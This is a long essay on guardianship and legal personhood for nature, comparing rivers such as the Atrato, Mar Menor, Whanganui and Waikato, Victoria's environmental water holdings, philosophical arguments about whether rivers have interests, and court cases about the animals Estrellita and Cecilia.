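A guardian's duties can conflict from the start, even if nobody has captured it. Colombia's environment ministry acknowledges its "double role" in its *Noveno Informe de avance de cumplimiento de la sentencia T-622* (2022). It represents the Atrato River and is also one of the bodies the court ordered to clean it up. If the ministry falls behind, it would have to complain about itself on the river's behalf. Oppla's *Rights of Nature and the Many Faces of Guardianship* finds the same problem in countries with constitutional rights of nature, where the state is nature's main guardian and also licenses the extraction that threatens it.

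In the Atrato case, the community guardians can criticise the ministry without risking their jobs. A follow-up committee, advised by a panel of experts, also monitors the judgment (Comité de Seguimiento, *Segundo Informe*, 2018). Judges have supervised the ministry directly as well. In December 2020 a court examined what the ministry had done specifically as the river's legal representative (Rama Judicial, *Auto de verificación de cumplimiento No. 004*, 2020).

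This is more supervision than almost any other river receives. It has produced paperwork, including nine progress reports by May 2022, but the ministry compiles those reports, and judges need information from people along the river to check them. The second guardian can therefore give the court useful evidence, even when it can't force the ministry to act.

### Inaction

Bangladesh's commission can do little even when it is willing to act, because it lacks the power to punish polluters. Other guardians have that power but don't use it. A lawsuit by a member of the public can help in either case, because it doesn't require the guardian's cooperation.

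In 2026 a plaintiff sued Murcia's regional government for not approving a land-use plan for the area that drains into the Mar Menor, as announced in BORM's *Resolución de la Dirección General de Ordenación del Territorio y Arquitectura*. The lagoon's official guardians would have needed agreement within their committees to bring such a case, and three of the 13 representatives work for that government.

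Such lawsuits work best when they demand a specific act, like approving an overdue plan. It's much harder to use them to make a guardian more energetic, because a judge can order a commission to meet but probably can't make its members inspect a river carefully or argue well for it.

### Too little money

The Atrato's community guardians have few resources, and members of the Mar Menor's three bodies receive no pay. Unpaid work favours people who have free time or whose employers pay them for the time. On the Committee of Representatives, the six officials presumably attend as part of their jobs, while the seven residents give up their own time.

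The Mar Menor's guardians may accept grants and donations, but if most of their money came from the environment ministry, they might hesitate to criticise it. A fund that belongs to the river, like the Whanganui's, avoids this problem.

Large sums spent on an ecosystem need an audit even when the guardians don't control the money. The Spanish government has a €675 million plan to restore the Mar Menor, launched in 2022. Piñero (2026) reports in *Mar Menor* that the government had spent a quarter of the money by December 2026, and that the independent evaluation of the results had only just begun. The ministry signed the evaluation agreement with two local universities in April 2026 (BOE, 2026).

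Starting the evaluation four years late may make it hard to separate the plan's effects from other changes. The evaluators are also not fully independent, because the ministry whose plan they assess is a party to their agreement, and Murcia, one of the two universities, helps appoint the lagoon's Scientific Committee. Te Pou Tupua's auditor is more independent, because New Zealand's Auditor-General works for Parliament rather than for ministers. But a financial audit tracks spending and doesn't measure whether the river is healthier.

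### Deadlock

Adding guardians protects a river from capture but makes it easier for the guardians to block each other. Te Pou Tupua has no way to break a tie, and on the Mar Menor two officials can stop a proposal.

The Mar Menor's guardianship system includes some ways around this. The chair of the Committee of Representatives rotates every year among the national government, the regional government and the residents, so no side controls the agenda for long. In the other two bodies, the chair has a casting vote. Members can also refer a dispute to the scientists. In October 2026 some residents wanted to ask the authorities to ban jet skis from the lagoon, and after an intense debate the committee decided to collect data for the Scientific Committee to consider. This may lead to a better decision or only postpone one, because the scientists' advice does not bind the committee.

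A simple majority vote would end most of the deadlocks, but seven of the 13 representatives are residents, so they could outvote both governments combined. The governments would have little reason to carry out decisions that all their officials had opposed, and the guardians don't have enough staff or money to restore the lagoon without the governments' help.

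## What personhood has delivered compared with owning water

The Whanganui River, a legal person, owns parts of its bed but none of its water. In the Australian state of Victoria, rivers are not legal persons, but a public body, the Victorian Environmental Water Holder, owns water for their benefit. It can release the water into a river, store it for the following year or sell it to other users.

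### A guardian with water to spend

Water users in Victoria trade water in a market. A farm or town holds an entitlement, which is a long-term right to take water. During the year, officials announce how much water each entitlement will yield, and the holder can use or sell that amount, called the allocation. High-reliability entitlements receive water first, so low-reliability ones may yield nothing in a dry year.

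Victoria's environment minister used to own the water entitlements meant for rivers. According to *Creating legal rights for rivers* (O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones, 2018), this exposed decisions about the water to political pressure during the severe drought of the 2000s. In 2010 the state parliament created the Water Holder to take over the entitlements. It is a separate legal person that can sue, sign contracts and own property. It has three part-time commissioners and a small staff, and the law requires it to use the water to improve the health of rivers, wetlands and other water ecosystems.

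The Victorian Environmental Water Holder's holdings yield about 674,500 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres) in an average year, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25*. Every year, regional agencies propose uses for the water, such as topping up a wetland or raising the flow of a river for a few weeks. The Water Holder combines the proposals into a plan with versions for drought, dry, average and wet conditions. In a drought, it aims to keep a few refuges wet so that some fish and plants survive. It usually needs more water in average and wet years, when fish can breed and move between rivers.

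In the year to June 2025, the Victorian Environmental Water Holder delivered 948,047 megalitres to 168 wetlands and stretches of river. Less than a fifth, 175,902 megalitres, was its own. The rest came from the federal government's environmental water holder and the Living Murray, a joint programme of several governments for the Murray River. According to its *Water release data*, the Water Holder delivered about 106,000 megalitres from July to early November 2026, including 33,000 of its own.

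The Water Holder can often keep unused water in a reservoir for the next year. This carryover matters because rivers need much of their water in winter and spring, soon after the water year begins in July, when allocations may still be small. In June 2025 the Water Holder had 493,789 megalitres left, including water it held for others. Nearly half of that would become available only if high-reliability entitlements on the Murray received their full allocation.

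It also trades water. In 2024-25 it bought 305 megalitres for A$26,941 to maintain critical flows in the Maribyrnong River, and sold 35,086 megalitres from three other river systems for A$5.2 million. A guardian with only protective rights has no water to sell in one river to help another.

### A dry year under two rules

An example with invented figures shows why it matters whether a river's guardian owns a share of the water. Suppose a river normally carries 1,000 units a year and its users may take a fixed 600, which leaves 400 in the river. In a dry year only 700 units arrive, but the users still take their 600, which leaves 100. A 30 per cent fall in the flow has cut the water left in the river by 75 per cent. If the guardian instead owns 40 per cent of the flow, the river keeps 280 units in the dry year and the users get 420.

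| Illustrative year | Total flow | River keeps if users take a fixed 600 | River keeps if its guardian owns 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 700 | 100 | 280 |
| Normal | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Wet | 1,300 | 700 | 520 |

Over these three years the river keeps 1,200 units under either rule, but the share gives it more in the dry year and less in the wet one. This is usually better for the river, since fish that die when it dries out cannot benefit from the next flood. It could harm a floodplain forest that depends on occasional large floods. A guardian with carryover could also store part of the wet year's 520 units for the next drought.

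Several of Victoria's real entitlements work like the 40 per cent share, but with much smaller percentages. The Victorian Environmental Water Holder's *Corporate Plan 2026-27 to 2029-30* lists shares ranging from 3.8 per cent of inflows on the upper Barwon River to 11.9 per cent on the Moorabool. The Water Holder also reports that climate change is reducing the environment's water more than the water for farms and towns. The fixed quota in the example has the same effect, probably for a similar reason, since part of the environment's water is whatever remains after other users take theirs.

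A legislature could protect the river in the dry year without giving it any property, by requiring users to leave at least 280 units in it. Victoria also has minimum-flow rules like this. The users would lose the same 180 units, so they would probably resist just as hard. But a guardian cannot store a minimum flow, sell it or send it to another river.

### Selling water to pay the bills

Owning water costs money, because the Water Holder has to pay other organisations to store and deliver it. For 2026-27 it has budgeted for income of A$8.9 million and spending of A$11.6 million. Victoria's government is contributing A$5.2 million of the income, most of it from a levy on water users. Funding from the levy has fallen from A$7.1 million to A$4.9 million in a year.

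The Water Holder is covering the gap with its savings, which come entirely from trading water. It expects them to shrink from A$11.1 million in June 2026 to A$0.5 million in June 2030.

This gives the Water Holder a reason to sell more water, and prices are highest when water is scarce. In the wet year of 2022-23, it sold 45,000 megalitres at an average of about A$15 a megalitre. In the generally dry year of 2025-26, it expected to receive about A$464 a megalitre for 10,000 megalitres. The Water Holder said it had made sure the environment's needs were covered before it sold water in 2024-25. But it has a large say in what those needs are, and it lists the loss of water through sales among its risks. New Zealand's Parliament removed a similar temptation by barring Te Pou Tupua from selling the riverbed that came from the Crown.

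The Victorian Environmental Water Holder (2026) calls itself an "accountable, independent guardian". It decides independently how to use its water, but the water minister creates and amends the entitlements that determine how much it owns. Still, to shrink an entitlement, the minister must take a formal step that people can notice and oppose, whereas under the fixed quota in the example, the river loses most of its water in a dry year without anyone deciding that it should.

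### Three arrangements compared

O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones compare the Water Holder with the Whanganui River and with the Ganges and Yamuna. They find that all three arrangements include the legal capacity to sue, make contracts and own property. They argue that these rights have an effect only if a river has somebody to act for it, enough time, money and expertise, and representatives with real power and some independence from government. They judge that Victoria and New Zealand largely meet these conditions and that the Indian ruling did not.

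The capacity to own property is of little use to a legal person until someone gives it property. Victoria gave the Water Holder water and New Zealand gave the Whanganui its riverbed and a fund, but the Indian court gave the Ganges nothing. The riverbed is a poor substitute for water on the Whanganui, where the Tongariro Power Scheme diverts 82 per cent of the river's headwaters, according to O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones.

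The comparison mainly covers how the three arrangements were designed. When it was published in 2018, only the Water Holder had been operating for several years.

Whether the Water Holder's record supports personhood for rivers is also debatable. O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones include it because it is a legal person that acts for the environment, but they acknowledge that Victoria did not explicitly give nature rights. Any competent agency with that much water would probably have done as well with it. Separate legal personality did help in one way, by taking the yearly decisions away from a minister whom irrigators could lobby.

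Owning water did not settle who should have authority over the rivers. The 2025-26 plan listed 300 possible waterings, including the first that Aboriginal groups had proposed, at two sites. The Water Holder acknowledges that these groups contribute largely through processes they did not design. On the Whanganui, by contrast, the law guarantees iwi a say in choosing the guardians.

### Counting laws

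Kauffman (2024), in *Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions*, analyses the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, an online database built by an international team of researchers. By August 2023 it listed 353 rights-of-nature initiatives in 31 countries and at the international level. Of these, 229 had been approved, 56 were awaiting a decision, and 68 had been rejected or overturned by voters, legislatures or courts.

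The United States had 138 of the 353 and Ecuador had 65, together more than half. Colombia had 18 and India had 12. The most common legal forms were court rulings (114) and local laws (113). American towns, cities and counties passed 91 of the local laws, which Kauffman attributes to gridlock in the national and state legislatures. National statutes were about a quarter as common as local laws, and Ecuador was the only country with rights of nature in its national constitution.

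Each initiative counts once, whatever its importance, so Ecuador's constitution adds as much to the total as a town ordinance or a ruling by a citizens' tribunal with no official authority.

Kauffman calls the growth exponential because the total doubled between 2011 and 2016 and again by 2021. But the same data show 41 new initiatives in 2019 and 27 in 2022, though researchers may have been slow to record the latest ones. May and colleagues' figure of more than 500 by June 2024 is hard to reconcile with 353 ten months earlier, unless someone added older initiatives or used a broader definition.

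The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), an American advocacy group, published its first *State of Rights of Nature Report* in June 2026. A promotional article in Whole Community News, *CELDF releases 1st ‘State of Rights of Nature Report’* (2026), reports that over 60 local governments and tribal nations in the United States and over 35 countries recognise nature's rights "in some way". Three years earlier, Kauffman found approved provisions in 24 countries. Some of the increase is probably real, but "in some way" could cover much more than approved provisions.

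CELDF has an interest in reporting high numbers. It helped the borough of Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, write a 2006 ordinance that treated ecosystems as persons, to keep sewage sludge and other waste out of an old mining pit. But it also warns in the report that powerful opponents could make the movement ineffective.

### The Lake Erie Bill of Rights

In 2014 toxic algae in Lake Erie left around half a million people in and near Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for several days. Farm fertiliser washing into the lake feeds the algae. In February 2019 the city's voters approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and allowed any resident to sue on its behalf.

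Drewes Farms, a farming business, sued the city the next day because it feared that using fertiliser would now make it liable. A year later a federal judge struck down the whole law. The judge found it so vague that nobody could tell what it prohibited, and held that Toledo had exceeded its powers by trying to regulate a lake that extends far beyond the city. The judge thought a narrower law might survive, and cited a city that had restricted phosphorus fertilisers.

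Toledo's experience was typical of local rights-of-nature laws in the United States. Kauffman reports that courts had overturned twelve initiatives worldwide, ten of them American. State and federal law override local ordinances, and no American court had upheld a rights-of-nature law against a challenge on that ground.

Ecuador's constitution contains language almost as broad as Toledo's. But no ordinary law can override a constitution, so Ecuadorian judges had to work out what the words required, as they did for the Aquepi River.

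### The Waikato and Waipā without personhood

The Waikato and Waipā rivers, in New Zealand's North Island, are not legal persons, but settlements between iwi and the Crown gave legal force to Te Ture Whaimana, a vision for restoring them. HortNZ's *Waikato Regional Council* (2026), a summary by the national growers' organisation, explains that the regional council's plan must "give effect to" this vision. That duty is stronger than the one to "recognise and provide for" the Whanganui's status.

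In 2012 the council started work on Plan Change 1, rules to limit the nitrogen, phosphorus, sediment and bacteria that reach the rivers. RMLA's *Final Environment Court decision issued on Waikato Regional Council Plan Change 1* (2026) describes it as the first step in an 80-year effort to make the water safe for gathering food along the rivers' whole length. In 2020 the plan drew 24 appeals on more than 1,000 points. The appellants before the Environment Court (2026) included the dairy company Fonterra and the Waikato River Authority, a public body whose members are appointed by iwi and the Crown.

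On 8 June 2026 the court told the council to make 20 changes and go ahead. According to Te Ao Māori News' *River iwi celebrate landmark victory after more than a decade* (2026), the court also reaffirmed Te Ture Whaimana as the primary framework for restoring the river system. The iwi said the decision would give the vision "practical and enforceable effect".

The government intervened within three months. Tukaki (2026), in *14 Years of Work Put on Ice*, reported in August that the plan faced a delay until 2032. In *Council responds to Government's RMA announcement*, Waikato Regional Council chair Warren Maher complained that the government had not asked for the council's advice. By October the Environment Court had confirmed its decision, but some appeals remained before the High Court. The council's *Healthy Rivers Plan for Change* warns that recent legislation will affect parts of the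 plan.

The Waikato case shows that a river can have strong legal protection without being a legal person. Legal personhood would probably not have prevented the delay, because Parliament can change the planning laws that apply to any river.

Owning water would not have solved the Waikato's main problem, which is pollution. A guardian with a large water entitlement could dilute the nitrogen from farms but could not stop it from reaching the river. Victoria's model suits rivers from which people take too much water.

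### From laws and victories to healthier rivers

Neither the Monitor's totals nor CELDF's show whether any river became cleaner or any forest stopped shrinking. A legislature can pass a law that nobody enforces, and a losing party can ignore a court order, as the local government did after the Vilcabamba ruling.

Court success rates are not much better as evidence. A rising rate, like Ecuador's, may only reflect new judges or better-chosen cases. A law that deterred every polluter would produce no victories, because nobody would have a reason to sue.

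To find out what personhood does for a river, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose nitrate in a river falls from 10 to 8 milligrams per litre in the five years after the river becomes a legal person. If nitrate in a similar river without personhood falls from 10 to 7 over the same period, perhaps because fertiliser became expensive, the first river's improvement is no evidence that personhood helped. If nitrate in the second river stays at 10, the improvement is some evidence that personhood helped.

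Ecosystems with legal personhood are hard to compare with others because legislatures and courts do not choose them at random. Some, like the Mar Menor lagoon, became legal persons after an ecological crisis, and part of any later recovery might have happened anyway. Others, like the Whanganui River, had defenders for generations who might have won protection for them without personhood. The Whanganui also received NZ$30 million with its new status, so the money could explain any improvement in its water.

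Comparisons between forests have the same problem, since trees in Los Cedros could easily outlast those in an average Ecuadorian forest simply because no road reaches them. A fair comparison would use other remote cloud forests where the state had granted mining concessions but no court had intervened.

In 2024-25 the Water Holder judged that 215 of its planned waterings were necessary, and that 88 per cent of these fully or partly succeeded. It scores a watering by the size, timing, duration and frequency of the flow, so a watering can count as a success even if the fish didn't breed.

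Rain also raises the score. In the wet year of 2022-23, 99 per cent of the necessary waterings succeeded, but 40 per cent of those successes involved no water that the Water Holder had actively managed. In the drier year of 2024-25, the score was lower, but only 15 per cent of the successes occurred without water that the Water Holder had actively managed.

To learn whether the water helps fish, birds and plants, the Water Holder relies mostly on monitoring that other government bodies pay for. It warns that ecological responses are complex and slow, and lists failing to achieve or demonstrate them among its main risks. It can at least show how many megalitres it put into each river, whereas Te Pou Tupua has no comparable figure. Researchers can test whether the Water Holder's flows made a difference.

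## How a guardian can know what is good for a river

Te Pou Tupua must act in the interests of the Whanganui River, and Victoria's Water Holder must improve the health of rivers and wetlands. Both duties make sense only if some conditions are better for a river than others. A guardian can measure flow, oxygen and fish numbers, but the measurements help only if the guardian already knows which of them should increase. Some philosophers think nothing is good or bad for a river itself. If they are right, a guardian needs some other basis for deciding what to do.

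### Whether anyone can wrong a river

Kurki defends this view in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, with an argument in four steps:

1. A legislature cannot turn something into a holder of rights merely by calling it one.
2. A thing can hold rights only if people can wrong it.
3. People can wrong only beings that feel, or groups of such beings.
4. A river does not feel, so it cannot hold rights.

A law can treat something as true without making it true. Kurki imagines a corrupt elite that creates a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, declares it a god that deserves public money, and appoints itself to speak for it. A judge in that country may have to reason as if the monster existed to work out who gets the money, but a scholar describing the arrangement does not have to, and would say that the law has enriched a few people. Similarly, Germany's commercial code treats a buyer who fails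 to return goods in time as having accepted them. This gives silence the same legal consequences as acceptance, even if the buyer never accepted anything.

Companies own property despite having no bodies or feelings, but Kurki argues that this does not show that a river could hold rights. In Kurki's account, "company" can mean either a bundle of rights and duties or the people who jointly hold that bundle. The people can hold rights, but the bundle itself cannot.

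The third step is the most contentious. A guardian who squanders an infant's money wrongs the infant. Someone who lets a neighbour's plant die may wrong the neighbour but, on Kurki's view, does not wrong the plant, because how people treat a plant does not matter to it. Rain is good for a plant in roughly the way that a whetstone is good for a knife, whereas an animal experiences its own condition as good or bad.

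This test gives an awkward result for people in permanent comas, who are legal persons everywhere but no longer feel anything. Kurki calls such cases exceedingly difficult and accepts that these patients may not hold rights. Many people would find that harder to accept than the idea that a river has rights.

If the river does not hold the rights in the Whanganui settlement, something else must, and Kurki thinks Te Awa Tupua is better understood as a foundation or trust, which has property, managers and a purpose. Some foundations pursue their purpose without representing anyone, but Kurki thinks the guardians here owe their duties to all the sentient beings that depend on the river, as a group. That group would include the people along its banks and presumably many of the animals in it.

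None of this makes the statute invalid, and Kurki accepts that calling the river a person may be a useful fiction. An English court once treated the island of Minorca as part of London so that a man wrongly imprisoned there could sue, and the fiction misled no one. Calling a river a person can likewise win it protection, or show respect for people who regard it as alive. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that the fiction is easy to maintain because nobody wants to marry a river or have it make business decisions.

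### Feinberg's custodians

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had already made a similar distinction in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He argued that a wilderness or the Taj Mahal needs people to look after it, and that some people may have that job, but that they do it for the sake of others who value the place. A mere thing "has no good of its own" because it has no wishes, aims or drives that anyone could help to satisfy.

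Feinberg concluded that nobody can represent a thing without interests, because it has no "behalf" to act on. A trustee of money left in a will for a dog's care is more than a custodian, because the trustee looks out for the dog's interests. By this standard, the members of Te Pou Tupua are only custodians, whatever the statute calls them.

Feinberg had more trouble with trees. He first counts a "direction of growth" among the possible sources of interests, and trees have one. He then excludes trees, arguing that interests require desires and desires require something like beliefs. This stricter test also excludes rivers, but a reader who preferred the first test could reasonably ask why trees have no interests.

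### The lawn that needs water

Stone anticipated the objection that a guardian could not judge a river's needs. He replied that an owner can tell that a lawn needs water from its dry blades, bald spots and yellowing. He thought these signs were clearer than those the US Attorney General uses to decide whether "the United States" wants to appeal against a judgment.

The example of a yellowing lawn answers the worry that natural things give no signs of their condition, but it assumes that the lawn should remain a lawn. If the owner stopped watering, tougher plants might replace the grass, and the yellow blades don't show which would be better. Feinberg made a similar point about cars, which need oil to run but lose nothing that matters to them when they stop. Gardeners also pinch the dead flowers off a bush to stop it from setting seed. When it blooms again, they say it is flourishing, but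 they are judging it by what they wanted from it.

The comparison with the United States is also weaker than it looks, because a country has citizens who can complain if the Attorney General misjudges its interests. Stone conceded in a footnote that judgments become less certain as the natural object gets larger. A guardian can fairly easily say that a stand of pines "wants" the smog to stop, but would find it much harder to say whether a mountain cares about the pines. A river with all its tributaries and wetlands is probably more like the mountain in this respect.

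### Goals without feelings

Perhaps a thing can have interests without feeling anything, if it has goals. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every organism has a good of its own because it works to keep itself going, consciously or not. Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, gives the example of a desk plant that grows towards the light and would do badly without it. Some philosophers think whole ecosystems also have a good of their own, since they can lose stability and complexity under stress.

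The extension to ecosystems is hard to defend. A forest may be stable only because its organisms are each keeping themselves alive, which would make stability a by-product rather than the forest's goal. Similarly, a river's reeds and fish may each have a good of their own without the river having one. Many ecologists also doubt that ecosystems settle into a lasting balance. The test is also too broad. Williams points out that radiators and machine-learning algorithms have goals in this sense, and Kurki cites an argument that flames and hurricanes would pass too.

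Williams therefore questions whether a right must rest on its holder's own interests. A journalist has a right to protect sources mainly because the public benefits from a free press, but the duty to respect that right is owed to the journalist. Legislators could similarly create duties to a river because people and animals depend on it, or because the legislators think it deserves respect. If only feeling beings could hold rights, companies, universities and states would lose theirs.

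The reply only partly succeeds. Kurki can say that companies and states consist of people with interests, and even the journalist has some stake in keeping a promise to a source. Williams gives a good reason to think that a legal right need not copy an earlier moral right. But this defends the river's legal status without helping its guardian much, because on this view what people owe the river depends on why they created the duty.

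### A bargain or an ancestor

Kramm looks for reasons that would persuade people to give nature rights even if they do not think it is alive or valuable in itself. One reason could be a bargain in which a fishing town refuses to share the cost of flood defences with upstream farmers unless the farmers accept the river as a legal person. The farmers could agree because they want the defences, without changing their minds about rivers.

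A bargain like this can end when one side no longer needs it, although Kramm thinks people's dependence on nature would give them a reason to renew it. The bargain might also permit as much exploitation as human survival requires. And agreement alone cannot make something a suitable holder of rights, since people could agree that unicorns are legal persons even though no unicorn exists to be wronged. Kramm suggests treating the holder as nature including the people who depend on it, but acknowledges that this idea needs work.

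The Whanganui settlement was partly a bargain. Letting the river own itself helped the Crown and the iwi break a stalemate over who had authority over it. Kramm notes that on Kurki's account the rights belong to a group of feeling beings, so the river cannot own itself.

Many Māori see this differently because they regard the river as an ancestor. Williams treats the Māori view as attributing something like feeling to rivers, and doubts that most philosophers or policymakers elsewhere would accept that. Kramm describes it as a view about kinship, in which people have received a great deal from the river and owe it something in return, whether or not the river feels. Kramm avoids the word "guardianship" for this relationship because it suggests an adult in charge of a child, whereas here the river is the elder.

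Feinberg's theory does not allow for such a debt. It allows the dead to have claims on the living, but only because they once had wishes, such as those in a will, and a river never did. The Māori view starts from the relationship rather than the river's wishes, so this difference does not refute it. The Māori view also gives a guardian guidance, because the river's descendants have customs about what they owe it. People outside that kinship have less reason to accept those customs as authoritative, unless a law requires them to take the customs into account, as in New Zealand.

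### The dam and the marsh

An imaginary river has a mill dam built in 1800. Every spring alewives, a kind of herring that lives in the sea and breeds in fresh water, gather below the dam and can go no further. Above it, silt has turned much of the millpond into a marsh where herons feed and a rare frog breeds. The mill has closed, and the river's guardian can have the dam removed. That would let the alewives through but drain the marsh.

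Removing a dam can help fish quickly. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *When Dams Come Down, Fish Come Back* (2022), the removal of a Connecticut dam in 2016 opened 17 miles of the Jeremy River. There were 127 sea lamprey nests above the site a year later and 165 in 2018. On Whitford Brook, where a dam had stood for about 350 years until 2015, more than 1,200 alewives later turned up above the site. Results vary, though, and a similar removal on the West River had brought back only 33 alewives by the same count.

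Stone's method of reading natural signs supports both removing the dam and keeping it. The fish crowding below the dam are a sign that they need to get past it, but if the dam were removed, the yellowing marsh plants would be a sign that they need the water back. A guardian who cares about stability would probably keep the dam, since the marsh has had two centuries to establish itself. But the same guardian would have opposed building the dam in 1800, for the sake of the fish.

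Kramm proposes that when people are unsure whether a project will harm nature, they should decide in nature's favour. This rule does not settle the case either, because removing the dam is a human project that will harm the marsh, while keeping it continues the harm that building it did to the fish.

*Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong* attributes the difficulty to nature being a "they", not an "it". For example, a large solar plant in California's Mojave Desert has avoided over a million tons of carbon dioxide emissions, by the article's rough estimate. It also occupies the habitat of a threatened tortoise, and the light from its mirrors burns thousands of birds to death each year. Economists can compare such effects by asking what people would pay to gain or avoid them, but that measures only their value to people. No similar scale exists for their value to a species or a desert.

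The answer can also depend on what counts as part of the river. If the river is only the channel, losing the marsh does not harm it, and the dam should probably go. Under the Whanganui statute, the river also includes connected wetlands, so both the fish and the marsh would be part of the river a guardian there was supposed to serve.

On Kurki's account, the guardian would ask how the people, herons, frogs and fish would fare. The answers are difficult to add up, but life can at least go well or badly for each of these creatures. One drawback is that a rare frog would count for no more than a common one, because a species as such feels nothing. Feinberg accepted this and based the duty to preserve species on the interests of future humans.

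### Three mandates

The guardian's decision therefore depends heavily on the mandate. One option is to tell the guardian to pursue the river's best interests, a phrase used in the law on children and in the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Rivers, which Williams quotes. This mandate lets a guardian respond to problems that nobody foresaw. But the guardian could honestly defend either removing the dam or keeping it, so a court would struggle to call either choice wrong. A dam owner who did not want to pay for the removal would only have to persuade the guardian that the marsh mattered more.

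A written list of values narrows the choice. The Whanganui's four values, for example, would make it hard to defend a plan that ignored the river's communities or treated one stretch as separate from the rest. Kramm sees an advantage in writing criteria for each ecosystem, since a good measure of a forest's condition may be useless for a coastal wetland. But a list can still contain both "free passage for fish" and "habitat for wetland species", so the guardian of the dammed river would still have to choose between them.

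The people who write the list can avoid this by ranking the values. They might put passage for native migratory fish ahead of any habitat that formed behind an artificial barrier. The guardian would then know to remove the dam, and anyone could see if they failed to. But the ranking may be wrong in a case the writers never imagined, for instance if the marsh held the last population of the frog.

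The third option is to restore the river to a past state. This works well after a sudden accident. If a factory poisons a stream on Tuesday, people can usually agree that the aim is to return it to its condition on Monday. Stone's proposal to charge polluters the cost of making a stream whole relies on much the same idea.

It is harder to know what is good for a river that has been dammed for two centuries, because somebody has to choose which year's conditions to restore. Restoring the river to its state in 1799 means removing the dam, while restoring it to its state in 1950 means keeping it. The older state may also be impossible to restore if the water is now too warm for the fish. EPA's *Not Stepping in the Same River Twice* (2021) advises planners to identify the challenges of each dam removal case by case, "guided by restoration objectives", which somebody has to set before the work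 begins.

A sensible mandate would probably combine all three. It could make the river's condition before an accident the target for restoration, rank the values for foreseeable conflicts, and leave other decisions to the guardian's judgment of the river's best interests.

### What evidence can correct

A dog's condition can show that its guardian has misunderstood what is good for it. If a trustee places a dog in an expensive kennel, believing it will be happiest there, and the dog stops eating and starts to limp, the trustee was wrong, even if the will recommended that kennel. Evidence does not settle every question about a dog's care, such as whether a painful operation is worth a few more months of life.

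A river's guardian can also make factual mistakes. If the guardian removes the dam to bring back the alewives and none have returned after ten years, the plan has failed by its own standard. The guardian can look for another barrier upstream or restock the river. But no count of fish or frogs can show that the guardian should have cared more about the marsh. Even the increase in lamprey nests on the Jeremy River is good news only by a standard people supplied. The same increase would be bad news in the upper Great Lakes, where sea lampreys are invasive.

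Someone who thinks a river's guardian is pursuing the wrong aim needs to argue with the people who wrote the mandate, or with those who can change it. These people decide what the aim should be. Their reasons can be good or bad, and the river's condition is relevant to many of those reasons. It is therefore important to settle in advance who may revise the mandate and how often. On the Whanganui, the body that writes the river's strategy also reviews it, but only Parliament can change the four values in the statute.

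## Animals represented by guardians

An animal's body can show that the people looking after it are mistaken, and a river's guardian rarely gets such clear evidence. Ana Burbano, a librarian in the Ecuadorian city of Ambato, kept a woolly monkey called Estrellita for 18 years and described herself as the monkey's mother. Burbano may have loved Estrellita, but the monkey's diet was bad for her. When officials seized Estrellita in 2019, a vet found her malnourished and underweight, with worn teeth and patchy fur.

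Animals are also harder to represent because their interests conflict. The Whanganui is one river, but a guardian for all the animals in its valley would represent millions of claimants, many of which prey on each other. Courts have mostly avoided this problem by considering one captive animal at a time.

### Estrellita

Police and environment officials took Estrellita from Burbano's house after an anonymous complaint and moved her to a zoo, where she died within a month. Burbano did not know Estrellita was dead when she went to court that December. She asked for habeas corpus, an order that requires whoever is holding a captive to justify the detention or release the captive, and for a licence to keep Estrellita at home. After learning of the death, she asked for the body and for a ruling that officials and the zoo's owner were responsible.

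In the Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022), seven of the nine judges held that the constitution's rights of nature also protect individual wild animals. They reasoned that the constitution protects nature at every level, from the single organism through populations and ecosystems to the whole biosphere. Harvard's animal law programme and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, had warned the judges that if only groups of animals had protection, hunters could take animals one at a time without violating nature's rights.

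The judges gave two principles for working out what an animal's rights are:

- The rights must fit the species. A condor eats carrion and a river dolphin eats fish, so a right to food requires different things for each.
- The rights must respect how species interact. A predator that kills its prey does not violate the prey's right to life.

The judges used the second principle to permit much killing by people, too. Humans may eat other animals, and officials may reduce a population that threatens an ecosystem, especially if the species is invasive. So an animal's right to life in Ecuador is much weaker than a person's. It mainly protects wild animals from being captured, traded or kept as pets.

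The court criticised Burbano for keeping a wild animal in a house, and the ministry for seizing Estrellita without studying what she needed after 18 years among people. The ministry issued the seizure order five days after taking her. Nobody proved what killed her. The zoo's vet blamed years of poor food, stress and confinement, while Burbano blamed the zoo. The judges ruled that the death had violated Estrellita's rights but refused habeas corpus, because by then the request concerned her dead body. They ordered the ministry to write rules for future seizures and told the National Assembly to pass an animal rights law.

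The judgment also addresses a weakness of open standing, which is that the person who sues may be wrong about what the animal needs. Burbano wanted to move Estrellita from one kind of captivity to another. The court said that judges must protect a wild animal's life, freedom and integrity for its own sake, whatever the plaintiff wants. They could, for example, send the animal to a sanctuary even if the plaintiff had asked to take it home.

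Legal representation helps an animal only if somebody sues in time. Anyone in Ecuador could have gone to court for Estrellita during the 18 years she lived in a house, where officials could see her from outside. But no one had a duty to sue, and the court ruled more than two years after she died.

### Cecilia

Cecilia, a chimpanzee, lived in a concrete cage at the zoo in Mendoza, Argentina, where summer temperatures passed 40°C. She was left alone after her two companions died in 2014 and 2015. AFADA, an association of animal rights lawyers, asked for habeas corpus and her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. The province objected that the law treats animals as things and that the association had no standing.

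In *Presented by A.F.A.D.A. about the Chimpanzee "Cecilia"* (2016), Judge María Alejandra Mauricio of Mendoza's Tercer Juzgado de Garantías declared Cecilia a "non human legal person" and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary. The judge had visited the zoo and found Cecilia in the only sunny corner, with an empty water dispenser and trees painted on the walls. Mauricio reasoned that great apes have legal capacity but, much like small children, are "incompetent to act", so an advocacy group, a state body or anyone defending a collective interest could represent them. Cecilia moved to the sanctuary in 2017, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor.

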